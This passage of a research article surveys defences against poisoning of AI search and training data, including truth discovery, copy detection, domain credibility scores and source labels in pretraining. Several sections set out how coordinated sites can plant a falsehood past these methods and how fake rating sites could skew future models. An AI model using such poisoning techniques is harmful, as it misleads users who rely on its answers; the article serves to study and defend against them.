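The main advantage of live search over training on bad text is that a provider can block a bad page as soon as someone finds it, without retraining the model. But so far, providers have mostly corrected individual answers. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions NPR sent to Microsoft, and Google has updated some of its responses. DuckDuckGo asks users to report bad answers and says it fixes them continuously. These corrections depend on someone noticing the error, and a differently worded question may still lead to the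 same false page.

Reddit told AdNews that its improved detection of coordinated posting had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but that it took no action against the poisoning group because the group's posts are "clearly satire". This policy is reasonable for human readers, but it means AI companies have to identify the satire themselves.

Blocking every site with user-written content would stop the attack in the Cornell study. With these sites blocked, one agent retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automated rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that such ratings may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which people often look for in forums. Blocking also works only for listed sites, and GDI's blocklist of propaganda sites did not clearly reduce Claude's false answers.

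Automatic detection did poorly. One common method flags text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. This catches the garbled passages in some older attacks, but the planted recommendations were easier to predict than genuine comments, so the filter would have removed real users' posts first. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a poisoned report closely resembled the clean report on the same question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov estimate that having a language model screen every user-written page would increase model calls by 7–11%, but they did not test how much planted text it would catch.

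## Knowledge-Based Trust: scoring websites by the facts they state

A program can use the facts a website states, rather than a list of bad sites, to estimate how reliable the site is. It can do this even for millions of sites that nobody has reviewed. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied this method to 119 million web pages in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015).

Scoring websites by the accuracy of their claims is circular without a list of known facts, because a program has to judge which claims are true by how reliable the sites stating them are. Truth-discovery methods start with a guess about each site's reliability and use it to estimate which claims are true. They then use those estimates to update each site's reliability, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

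### Weighing votes by accuracy

Let A be a site's accuracy, the probability that an answer it gives is correct. Suppose that a question has one true answer and n false ones, and that a site that gets it wrong is equally likely to give any of the false ones. The site then gives a particular answer with probability A if that answer is true, and (1 − A)/n if it is false. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, use the logarithm of the ratio as the weight of the site's vote:

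weight = ln[nA / (1 − A)]

With ten possible false answers, a site that is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 6.9, and one that is right half the time gets 2.3. One 99% site therefore counts about as much as three 50% sites that agree with each other. A site that guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

Suppose three sites list the founding years of five museums. Site A is right about all five, B about the first three, and C about the first and fourth. No two sites make the same mistake, so they give three different years for the fifth museum, and a simple vote ends in a tie.

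In the first round, the program assumes that every site is 80% accurate, which gives each vote a weight of 3.69. It adds up the weights behind each answer, raises e to that total, and scales the results so that the probabilities of the eleven possible answers sum to one. For the second museum, where A and B agree, the correct year gets a probability of 97%. For the fifth, each site's answer gets 31%.

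A site's new accuracy is the average probability of its answers, which is 84% for A, 66% for B and 47% for C. The second-round weights are therefore 4.0, 2.9 and 2.2, and the probability of A's answer for the fifth museum rises to 60%. The program now favors that answer, although no other site gives it, because other sites give the same answers as A on other questions.

### Google's run on 119 million pages

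To apply this to the web, Google needed facts in a form that a program could compare. It used 16 extractors to turn web text into three-part statements such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). By July 2014, the extractors had produced 2.8 billion statements from more than 2 billion pages.

Extractors make mistakes far more often than the pages do, so a simple method would penalize many sites for claims they never made. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extractors. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Because of their errors, the extractors report "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each, which looks like a tie.

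Knowledge-Based Trust therefore first estimates whether a page actually makes each extracted statement. A report counts for more if it comes from an extractor that rarely invents statements, and a good extractor's failure to find a statement counts against it. For one of the "Kenya" pages, a poor extractor reported "USA", which added 0.4 to the score for that reading. The better extractors did not find "USA" there, which lowered the total to −9.4, so the program assigned almost no probability to that reading. After the misreadings are discounted, four pages support "USA" and two support "Kenya". If each page is 60% accurate, "USA" gets a probability of 99.5%.

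A site's trust score is the average probability that its statements are true, with each statement weighted by the probability that the site really makes it. Stating few facts does not lower a site's score, but a score based on one or two facts would be unreliable, and 74% of pages supplied fewer than five. The program can combine these pages with others from the same site. About 6% of the pages and 22% of the websites had at least five usable statements.

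The program ranked true statements above false ones much better when it based its initial guess of each source's accuracy on Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of assuming every source was 80% accurate. Its score rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. This probably overstates the improvement, because the test also took its correct answers largely from Freebase. The researchers counted a statement as false if Freebase listed only a different value. If Freebase was out of date, a site that correctly named a company's new chief executive could therefore start with a lower accuracy estimate than one that still named the old one.

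### Manual checks and popularity

The researchers took 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten statements from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Of the other 15, 12 had too many trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. Two had facts unrelated to the site's subject, and two had extraction errors. One site had two of these problems. None was listed as failing because it stated false facts.

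This is good evidence that high scores usually go to sites whose simple facts are right. The check did not cover sites with low scores or test the kinds of claims propagandists care about. A claim about why a war began rarely fits into a three-part statement, so a propaganda site might score well by getting capitals and birthdays right, and it could easily add such facts to raise its score.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues compared their trust scores with PageRank, which rates a page by the links that point to it and so mostly measures popularity. Across 2,000 random websites, the two were almost unrelated. Only 20 of 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Scoring facts can therefore find accurate sites that a filter based on popularity would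 miss because few other sites link to them.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Google's run treated websites as independent, because the available methods for detecting copies could not handle billions of pages. If a fourth site, D, copied all its answers from C in the museum example, the vote on the second and third museums would be tied, and C's wrong year for the fifth would win with two votes.

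Weighting votes by accuracy makes this worse. After the first round, C and D have an estimated accuracy of 79%, compared with 60% for A and 40% for B. In the second round, C's wrong years win for the second, third and fifth museums. In simulations with many copiers, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava also found that methods that weighted votes by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than simple voting.

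Their solution was to look for shared mistakes. Two accurate sites will agree on most facts even if they have never seen each other, but they are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer independently. Suppose that sites are wrong 20% of the time, copiers copy 80% of their answers, and each question has ten possible false answers. Bayes' rule then gives these changes in the odds that one site copies from the other:

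- Each shared true answer multiplies the odds by 1.2.
- Each shared false answer multiplies them by about 40.
- Each disagreement divides them by 5.

If the initial probability of copying is 20%, five shared true answers raise it only to 38%. C and D share two true answers and three false ones, which raises the probability above 99.99%. The method then reduces the weight of D's vote to about one fifth, the probability that D found the answer independently. The table shows the probability of the correct year for the fifth museum, assuming the copying occurred.

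| Votes counted | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 31% | 60% |
| All four in full | 2% | 1% |
| All four, with D at one fifth | 23% | 52% |

A real program starts without information about which shared answers are false, so it re-estimates copying along with truth and accuracy in every round. In an example from the paper, the program's first-round estimate was an 87% chance that copying linked two sites that shared only true answers. This fell to 18% once its estimates of the truth had improved. For three sites that shared false answers, it stayed at 97% or higher.

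The researchers tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Simple voting got 71% right. Weighting each shop's vote by its accuracy gave 79%, allowing for copying between shops gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. Of 2,916 pairs of shops that had at least ten books in common, 508 appeared to be linked by copying. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most were large but not especially reliable, and a vote among those ten got only 58% right.

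### Sites that are wrong and sites that are out of date

A score based on a single snapshot treats a restaurant guide that invents restaurants the same as one that is slow to remove those that have closed. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, also from 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used the history of each site's updates to tell these apart. They replaced the single accuracy score with three measures:

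- Coverage is the share of real changes that the site records.
- Exactness is high if the site rarely records a wrong value.
- Freshness describes how quickly the site records the changes that it does catch.

Low exactness means that a site is often wrong, while low coverage or freshness means that it is often out of date.

The researchers collected listings from 12 Manhattan restaurant sites once a week for eight weeks in early 2009. They phoned all 467 restaurants that at least one site had removed or marked as closed, and found that 280 had closed. One site, TasteSpace, had an exactness of 0.97 but a freshness of only 0.30, and it still listed 123 of the closed restaurants. Its entries had mostly been right when it made them, so it would be a reasonable source for where a restaurant used to be, but a poor one for which restaurants are still open.

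The next table compares ways of deciding which of the 467 restaurants had closed.

| Method | Reported closures that were real | Real closures found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust any removal | 60% | 100% |
| Require removal by two sites | 94% | 34% |
| Weekly vote among the sites | 70% | 93% |
| The three measures | 83% | 88% |
| The three measures and copy detection | 86% | 87% |
| Google Maps | 84% | 19% |

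Requiring two sites to agree missed two-thirds of the closures, because news of a change usually appears on one site first. In any system meant to stay current, such a rule will reject many new facts along with the false ones. The three measures found far more closures with only a moderate loss of precision, and copy detection added little here.

Update histories also help to identify copiers. A site that always updates after another may just be slow, but adding information that is already out of date is stronger evidence of copying. FoodBuzz, for example, added restaurants after they had closed. The researchers had no record of which sites had copied from which, so they could not directly check whether the suspected copiers were real ones.

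The model gives each site one value for each measure over the whole period. These values would therefore be slow to reflect a sudden change, such as when someone buys an expired domain name with a good record and starts publishing false claims there.

### Groups that mix true facts with a lie

Copy detection works best against careless copiers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated 25 websites, only five of them independent, and a separate group of sites that tried to plant a falsehood. One member of the group produced its own answers. The others copied some answers from it and gave random answers elsewhere, but all of them gave the same false answer to the target question.

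| The group's source on other questions | Share copied | Sites needed to plant one falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half wrong | 100% | more than 1,000 |
| Half wrong | 80% | about 500 |
| Half wrong | 50% | 6 |
| Always right | 100% | more than 1,000 |
| Always right | 80% | 4 |

Four sites were enough to get a planted answer accepted when they were accurate on most other questions and did not copy everything. The odds in the museum example help explain this. A hundred shared true answers would multiply the odds of copying by about 80 million, so perfect copies of an accurate site still stand out. But if the sites agree on only 80 answers and differ on 20, the disagreements outweigh the agreements, and the sites look independent. Their votes also carry a high weight because they are accurate. Once the program accepts the planted answer as true, it stops counting that answer as a shared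 mistake.

The paper concludes that the method prevents falsification "in most cases", which seems too optimistic when an attacker wants to plant only one falsehood. The method did better against attackers who wanted to plant more, since planting five falsehoods took more than 700 otherwise accurate sites. But a group that copied less needed no more than 100 sites to plant 50 falsehoods.

Rewording copies would not help the attackers much, because the method compares the answers that sites give, such as a date or a list of authors. Two differently worded articles with the same false date still share a mistake. This is an advantage over the duplicate filters for training data, but it depends on a program extracting the claims correctly. The Pravda network duplicates its articles, so it is more like the careless copiers, at least where its claims are simple enough to extract.

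*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection relies on shared mistakes, so it becomes ineffective when sites copy from a good source. Detection also has trouble with indirect copying, where a site copies from another copier. *SmartMTD* (2017) is meant to deal with this by mapping agreement among all the sources at once. A source gets a high dependence score if many others repeat its claims, especially claims that are probably false. This should help against large groups, but it still needs a fairly good estimate of which claims are false.

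### Attacks on truth discovery

Most research on deliberate attacks concerns crowdsourcing, where many workers answer the same questions and a program gives more weight to answers from workers it judges reliable. *Attack under Disguise* finds that this weighting tolerates some poisoning, but that attackers can hide from it by agreeing with honest workers on questions whose results they cannot change. This gives their answers more weight on other questions. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* describes a similar attack on systems that combine workers' sensor readings.

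Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked a system in which 38 workers had rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. Malicious workers making up 10% of the total, or about four people, raised the average error to 93.69. The paper measures error as squared distance, so this corresponds to only roughly 10 points on the scale, though that is still a large effect for so few people.

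They also tested two defences. One divides the workers into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group, and takes the median of the averages, so a few attackers can distort only a few groups. The other removes workers who have an unusually large influence on the result. Both defences reduced the damage substantially, but they are less promising for the open web, where an attacker's sites can outnumber the honest ones on an obscure subject.

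*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) also used data on book authors, adding ten false sources and running four established truth-discovery methods. The table shows the share of author lists that each method got right.

| Method | Ten different false answers | Ten copies of one false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthFinder | 53% | 1% |
| CRH | 58% | 23% |
| CATD | 55% | 10% |
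| ACCU | 53% | 6% |

Coordinated falsehoods severely harmed every method, while unrelated ones did little harm. ACCU, the accuracy-weighted method from the 2009 work, exists with and without copy detection, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that 1,000 perfect copies could fail. The paper's proposed system scored 63% in both conditions.

### Truth discovery with language models

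Language models make it easier to apply these methods to ordinary text because they can answer a question from a page without an extractor for each type of fact. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a search system that does this. The system runs the model on the same question once for each source, using only that source's documents, and groups answers with the same meaning. It then alternates between choosing an answer by weighted vote and re-estimating how often each source agrees with the winning answer.

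The system answers users' questions from only a few of the most reliable sources that cover the subject, to save computing time. In tests with simulated sources, including some that were right only 10% of the time, it consistently did better than a simple majority vote and ordinary retrieval. It estimates reliability without human fact-checking, but the estimation procedure doesn't check for copying, so sites that copied from each other could raise their own scores, as C and D did in the museum example.

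Other recent systems estimate reliability without using agreement between sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each document a fixed reliability score based on the type of source it comes from, and multiplies this by a measure of how well the document matches the question. New sites can't raise their scores by agreeing with each other or by publishing true facts. However, careful and careless sites of the same type get the same score, and a site's score doesn't change if the site gets worse.

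*CoVer* (2026), a fact-checking method, examines how closely the pieces of evidence on a claim agree instead of rating their sources. This could help when a site is too new to have a record, but not when a coordinated group supplies most of the evidence.

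## Rating web domains as they change: CrediBench and article-based scores

A website can become less reliable when it gets new owners or editors, or when someone buys its expired domain name. Most truth-discovery methods give a site one score for the whole period they study, and need many checkable facts. Researchers have since tried to rate sites from other evidence, including links, page text and dated articles.

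### Links, text and time

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) used monthly Common Crawl snapshots to map the links between domains (website names such as reuters.com). They released eight monthly maps and analysed three, from October to December 2024. Each of these three has 45 to 51 million domains and 1.0 to 1.2 billion links, along with text from the pages. The researchers left out domains with fewer than three links.

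Their program predicts a domain's rating from three kinds of information:

- Links: a neural network gives each domain a list of numbers and updates it using the lists of the domains it is linked with. After three rounds, the list reflects sites up to three links away. In the links-only version the lists start out random, so the network can learn only from the pattern of links.
- Text: a language model converts six pages from each domain into another list of numbers, which is similar for pages with similar content.
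- Time: the program averages each list over two or three months.

A second, smaller network predicts the rating from both lists. The researchers tested it on expert scores from 0 to 1 for news sites and on a larger set of 662,575 domains that other datasets label as credible or not. The table shows the best December result for each kind of information.

| Method | Average error, news scores | Correct, credible or not |
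| --- | --- | --- |
| Same guess for every domain | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Language model given only the name | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| Earlier method using link statistics | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Links | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the average error fell from 0.162 to 0.107 and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. The error of 0.162 is a weak baseline, because it comes from a language model that sees only the domain's name and does barely better than a constant guess. The best earlier method had an error of 0.145, but the researchers could rebuild it with only some of its original features. An error of 0.107 is about the difference between the expert scores of the New York Times (0.86) and the Guardian (0.75).

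Adding earlier months reduced the error by only 0.004 and raised accuracy by 1.4 points. This doesn't show that the program can track changes in a site, because each news site has one fixed score, based on ratings from 2022. Averaging may help mainly by smoothing out differences in which pages Common Crawl happened to collect each month.

The 85% accuracy is also weak evidence of how well false news can be detected. Over 90% of the labels came from datasets about phishing, in which fake sites trick people into giving away passwords, and less than 1% came from datasets about misinformation. In a separate test, a program trained only on the phishing labels got 76.4% of the full test set right, nearly matching the 77.4% for a program trained on all the labels. A program trained only on the misinformation labels got 47.1% right, which is worse than guessing.

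Link patterns go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links appeared in all three months. A program trained only on October's links was right 73.0% of the time for October but 47.5% for November. When the program also used text, its accuracy hardly changed, from 81.4% in October to 81.2% in November.

### Rating a site from its articles

A new site has few links and no reputation, so Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a system that uses a site's articles and their dates but never its name. The language model Llama 3.3 compares each article with Google search results and labels it factual, mixed or misleading. It also checks for political bias, propaganda and deceptive titles. The system then calculates the share of articles with each label, and a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests)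 turns these shares into a rating.

Recent articles count for more:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

For example, the site act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The newest gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.1 each, for a total of 1.4. The 2025 article therefore has 71% of the total weight, compared with 20% if all five counted equally. Llama labelled that article factual when the correct label was mixed, and this one mistake raised the site's rating from medium to high.

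The researchers tested the system on 300 domains that the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had assessed. The system matched MBFC's five-level factuality rating 90% of the time without time weights and 95% with them. For overall credibility, which has three levels, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 88.4%.

Some of the improvement in factuality may not come from the dates. According to the paper, the unweighted version used the number of articles with each label, while the weighted version used proportions, which make it easier to compare a site with hundreds of articles to one with five. The weights raised cbssports.com's share of factual articles only from about 0.89 to 0.90, but this was enough to correct its rating.

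In another test, the system rated 60 domains from articles published after Llama's release and got 92% right. GPT-5.5, which rated the same domains from its training data alone, got 56%. Only 30 of the domains were new sites, and the other 30 were established sites with new articles.

The system needs several articles from a site to work well. In the round of testing the researchers examined in detail, all 11 errors involved sites with fewer than eight articles. The dataset's only Fox News article was accurate and neutral, so the system rated the site high, while MBFC rates it low.

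The weighting formula is slow to reflect a change of ownership. It weights articles by calendar year, so if someone buys a site in June, the articles from January to May count as much as those the new owner publishes that year. And if a site has published the same number of articles every year for ten years, the latest year makes up only 34% of the total weight.

### How much of the past to count

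Suppose 95 of a site's first 100 claims are correct. The site then changes hands, and only 2 of the next 20 are correct. If every claim counts equally, the score is 97/120, or 0.81, and the site still looks fairly reliable. If each old claim counts one fifth as much as a new one, the score is (19 + 2)/(20 + 20), or 0.53. Both scores are far above the site's accuracy under the new owner, which is 0.10.

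Ignoring the old claims would give the right answer here, but it would make the scores of unchanged sites unstable. A site that is right 95% of the time has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake in five claims, so a score based on its last five claims would often fall to 0.80 or lower even though its accuracy had not changed.

One simple compromise is to multiply the weight of every old claim by a fixed factor each time a new claim arrives. The table compares factors of 0.9 (short memory) and 0.99 (long memory) for sites that already have a long record.

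| | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score is as noisy as an average of | 19 claims | 199 claims |
| New claims needed to outweigh the old record | 7 | 69 |
| True claims that raise a score from 0 to 0.8 | 16 | 161 |
| False claims a site scoring 0.95 can make before falling below 0.8 | 1 | 17 |

The last two rows matter for an attacker who earns trust before abusing it. A long memory makes trust harder to earn than a short one does, but it also lets the attacker publish more false claims before the score drops. Even having to publish 161 true claims may not be much of an obstacle, since simple facts are easy to copy. Neither setting offers much protection against an attacker who needs only one false claim.

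A program could also keep a long record of each site but discard it when the site's behaviour changes abruptly. If a site is still 95% reliable, the chance that at least three of its next four claims are wrong is about 1 in 2,000, so that many errors would be good evidence of a change. But if a program ran this test once on 45 million such sites, it would wrongly flag about 22,000 of them. It could also miss a site that got worse gradually.

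Neither Kondrup and colleagues nor Eldifrawi and colleagues tested their methods on sites known to have changed owners, so it is unknown how quickly either method would detect such a change.

### What the expert ratings measure

Both studies count a prediction as correct if it matches existing ratings. CrediBench's news scores come from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which combined ratings from six expert sources for 11,520 domains. Correlations between the sources ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A single underlying score explained 68% of the variation in the combined data.

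The experts probably agree less than these figures suggest, because some of the sources are not independent. One lists sites that MBFC had rated as having low credibility, and another combines lists from various media and fact-checking organisations. Agreement between such sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones, as it is with copied web pages.

The 68% figure also depends on estimated ratings. Most sources had rated only a minority of the sites, so a program filled in the rest. Lin and colleagues produced several versions of the completed data and chose the one in which the sources agreed most. That choice could exaggerate the agreement, although their simulations suggest that the method recovers missing ratings fairly well.

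Experts can disagree sharply about individual sites. Common Dreams, for example, received 0.75 from MBFC, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from a panel of professional fact-checkers.

Expert ratings also measure more than the accuracy of a site's claims. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes a score from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. An accurate site could therefore lose points for a lack of transparency.

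Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, examined how NewsGuard's database varies over time and between countries. An earlier abstract of the study describes the ratings as stable over time. This could mean that few sites change, or that raters are slow to notice when they do. Either way, developers have few examples for training a program to recognise a change.

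In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, Jana Lasser, one of the study's researchers, warns that dividing sites into "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy" can make the measured amount of unreliable information vary widely as the database changes. She recommends using the point score instead, which is more stable.

NewsGuard remains politically disputed despite the finding of no bias. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which strongly favours NewsGuard, reports that the conservative broadcaster Newsmax objected to its rating. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then took action against NewsGuard, which sued. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges have since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about how an FTC investigation and an advertising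 merger settlement had harmed the company. Other raters also give Newsmax middling or low scores: 0.50 from MBFC, 0.49 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.14 from the fact-checkers.

Public opinion helps explain why such ratings are controversial. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared MBFC's factuality ratings of 27 American outlets with how much survey respondents trusted them. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for Independents and −0.47 for Republicans, although the Republican figure was not statistically significant. These results suggest that many Republicans would disagree with a chatbot that chose its sources by MBFC's ratings, though they don't show which group is right.

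*Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, describes MBFC's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats them as one professional standard rather than as the truth about any outlet.

### Language models as raters

Asking a language model to rate sites is much cheaper than employing experts, but the models' ratings match experts' only moderately. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models the names of 7,523 news sites. On the sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and experts. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they were trained on similar data. If so, asking several of them adds little evidence.

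Only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. Within each company's range, larger models more often declined to rate a site for lack of information, while smaller models made more mistakes. Five of the nine confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Web search helps with unfamiliar sites. Kondrup and colleagues found that it cut the share of news sites GPT-5-mini refused to rate from 19% to 6%, but reduced the average error only from 0.162 to 0.158.

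Some models make up a reputation for a domain instead of declining to answer. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 about gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates as having low credibility, and the model described it as an established charity with a four-star rating. They report that the model made this up.

Models agreed with experts much more closely in Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study of 47 well-known American and German outlets, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 for credibility. But the models may have been recalling published ratings. One of them, GPT-OSS, named MBFC or another rating organisation in 1.8% of its explanations. If models rely on memorised ratings, they will be least useful for new sites and for old ones that have changed since the experts last checked them.

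Seven of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's study also favoured left-leaning sites, relative to expert ratings. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced this bias and brought its ratings somewhat closer to the experts'. In the later study, the models' ratings of German and American outlets correlated more closely with experts' ratings than with those of any political group. Some of a model's apparent political bias may therefore come from the expert opinions it learned.

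*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) found that models associate credibility with particular linguistic features, which could help a propaganda site that imitates the style of professional news. Yang and Menczer point out that someone could manipulate ratings more directly by creating fake websites that review news sources, so that future models learn the false ratings from their training data.

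## Source labels in training: whether a model can learn whom to trust

Developers normally discard a page's web address, so the model trains on the text without any direct sign of who published it. They could instead put a label in front of each document, such as its address or an outside credibility score for its domain, and let the model learn what the label implies.

Source labels are said to speed up learning, make a model favor reliable sources, and protect it against poisoning. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a model could learn faster from labelled pages and still adopt whichever statement most of them repeat.

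### An experiment with meaningless labels

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) provides the best evidence that a model can learn which source to believe. The researchers further trained the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia in two stages.

In the first stage, the model was trained on statements that gave famous people aliases, and on questions and answers about those aliases. Each statement began with one of two labels, both random six-character strings. A statement with the reliable label might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where qwerty is the label and xyz is the alias, and the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra, such as that she was a queen. A statement with the unreliable label might link abc to Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. The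 statements and questions were in separate documents, so the model could learn the difference between the labels only by connecting them.

The second stage contained only statements, all about new aliases and new people, and nothing in it showed which were true. Suppose a statement with the reliable label linked bgn to Darwin, and one with the unreliable label linked qwe to Curie. When the researchers asked about both, the model was more likely to answer as if bgn were Darwin than as if qwe were Curie. They call the difference "small but significant" and show its size only in graphs, averaged over 20 runs. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

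The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers also found it in Llama 2 7B and, more weakly, in a tiny model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

The model also partly absorbed statements under the unreliable label, even in the first stage, where doing so made its answers slightly worse. When the second stage included a label the model had never seen, the model named the people behind that label's aliases more often than those behind the reliable label's aliases. The researchers could not explain this, although the reliable label did better when they combined the two stages. The main experiment is therefore clearer evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it gives extra weight to a good one.

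The researchers also varied how well the labels predicted accuracy in the first stage. When statements under each label were true half the time, the labels made no difference. When statements under the reliable label were true 95% of the time and those under the unreliable label were false 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements under the reliable label more than true ones under the unreliable label, even though the training questions contradicted the false statements. If this carries over to real websites, a model could absorb an occasional lie from a site with a good record more than the truth from a site with a bad one.

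### Why a label might change what a model learns

Each piece of training text produces a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient g of a statement with the gradient h of a question about the same alias, using

similarity = (g · h) / (|g| |h|).

The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. After the first stage, but before the model had seen any of the new statements, the similarity was higher for statements with the reliable label. Learning a statement with the reliable label therefore also moved the model closer to the right answers about that person.

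The researchers suggest that training on small batches of text favors parameters where the gradients of different texts agree. The effect weakened with larger batches and almost disappeared when nearly all the data went into one batch, which supports this explanation. But larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task, so the test is not conclusive. A measure based on the distance between gradients showed no difference, or possibly a difference in the opposite direction.

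Alternatively, the model could store each statement with its label and check the label when it answers. This is unlikely because, in the standard setup, the researchers could not read the label from the model's internal state while it processed a question. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation for the rest of its training data.

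In these experiments, a source was "reliable" if its statements agreed with other training text. The model was therefore doing something like truth discovery, which can also accept false claims that many sources repeat. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model if enough other text seems to support them. They used only artificial datasets and describe testing on real training data as an important next step.

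### Web addresses and faster learning

A larger experiment used real web addresses, but it measured learning speed rather than trust. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. The training loss covered only the document, so the model never had to predict the address.

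A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens with web addresses included, and 55.7 without them. Training without addresses took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so including them reduced the data needed by a third. The researchers found gains at all four model sizes they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but they ran each experiment only once.

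Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the model didn't need to know that a name like Wikipedia suggests an encyclopedia. The benefit seems to come from knowing which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well as addresses, so the documents don't have to be grouped by source.

The random strings don't rule out learned trust, since the labels in the alias experiment were also random and the model still learned which ones to trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may organise its knowledge better without learning anything about the sources' quality. Their experiments don't show which hypothesis is right.

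Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used full web addresses, including the part that identifies the page, and left the label empty for a random 10% of the data throughout training. With addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the final averages were almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7.

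Labels rating a page's educational quality on a three-level scale made no difference. The researchers also saw no gain from Gao and colleagues' method of dropping the addresses at the end of training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain the lack of gain.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025), a follow-up, changed the conclusion about quality scores. It found that when the scores had two digits instead of one, a model trained on 60 billion tokens also matched one trained on 100 billion ordinary tokens. The table shows average results on nine tests after training on 100 billion tokens.

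| Label in front of each document | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, freely worded | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

The domain name accounts for about half of the full address's gain. The rest of an address often describes the page's subject rather than its publisher. Even five tokens that carried no information about the document gave 0.4 of the 1.0 points, and the model had learned to use them differently for documents of high and low quality. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model extra tokens in which to record such distinctions, whether or not the developer labels those distinctions.

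Training with both an address and a detailed quality score gave no lasting improvement over ordinary training, so a developer who adds credibility scores to addresses can't assume that the benefits will add up.

These results support the claim that labels speed up learning, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Developers train commercial models on far more text, and it is unclear how much of the speedup would remain.

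### Whether labels make a model favor reliable sources

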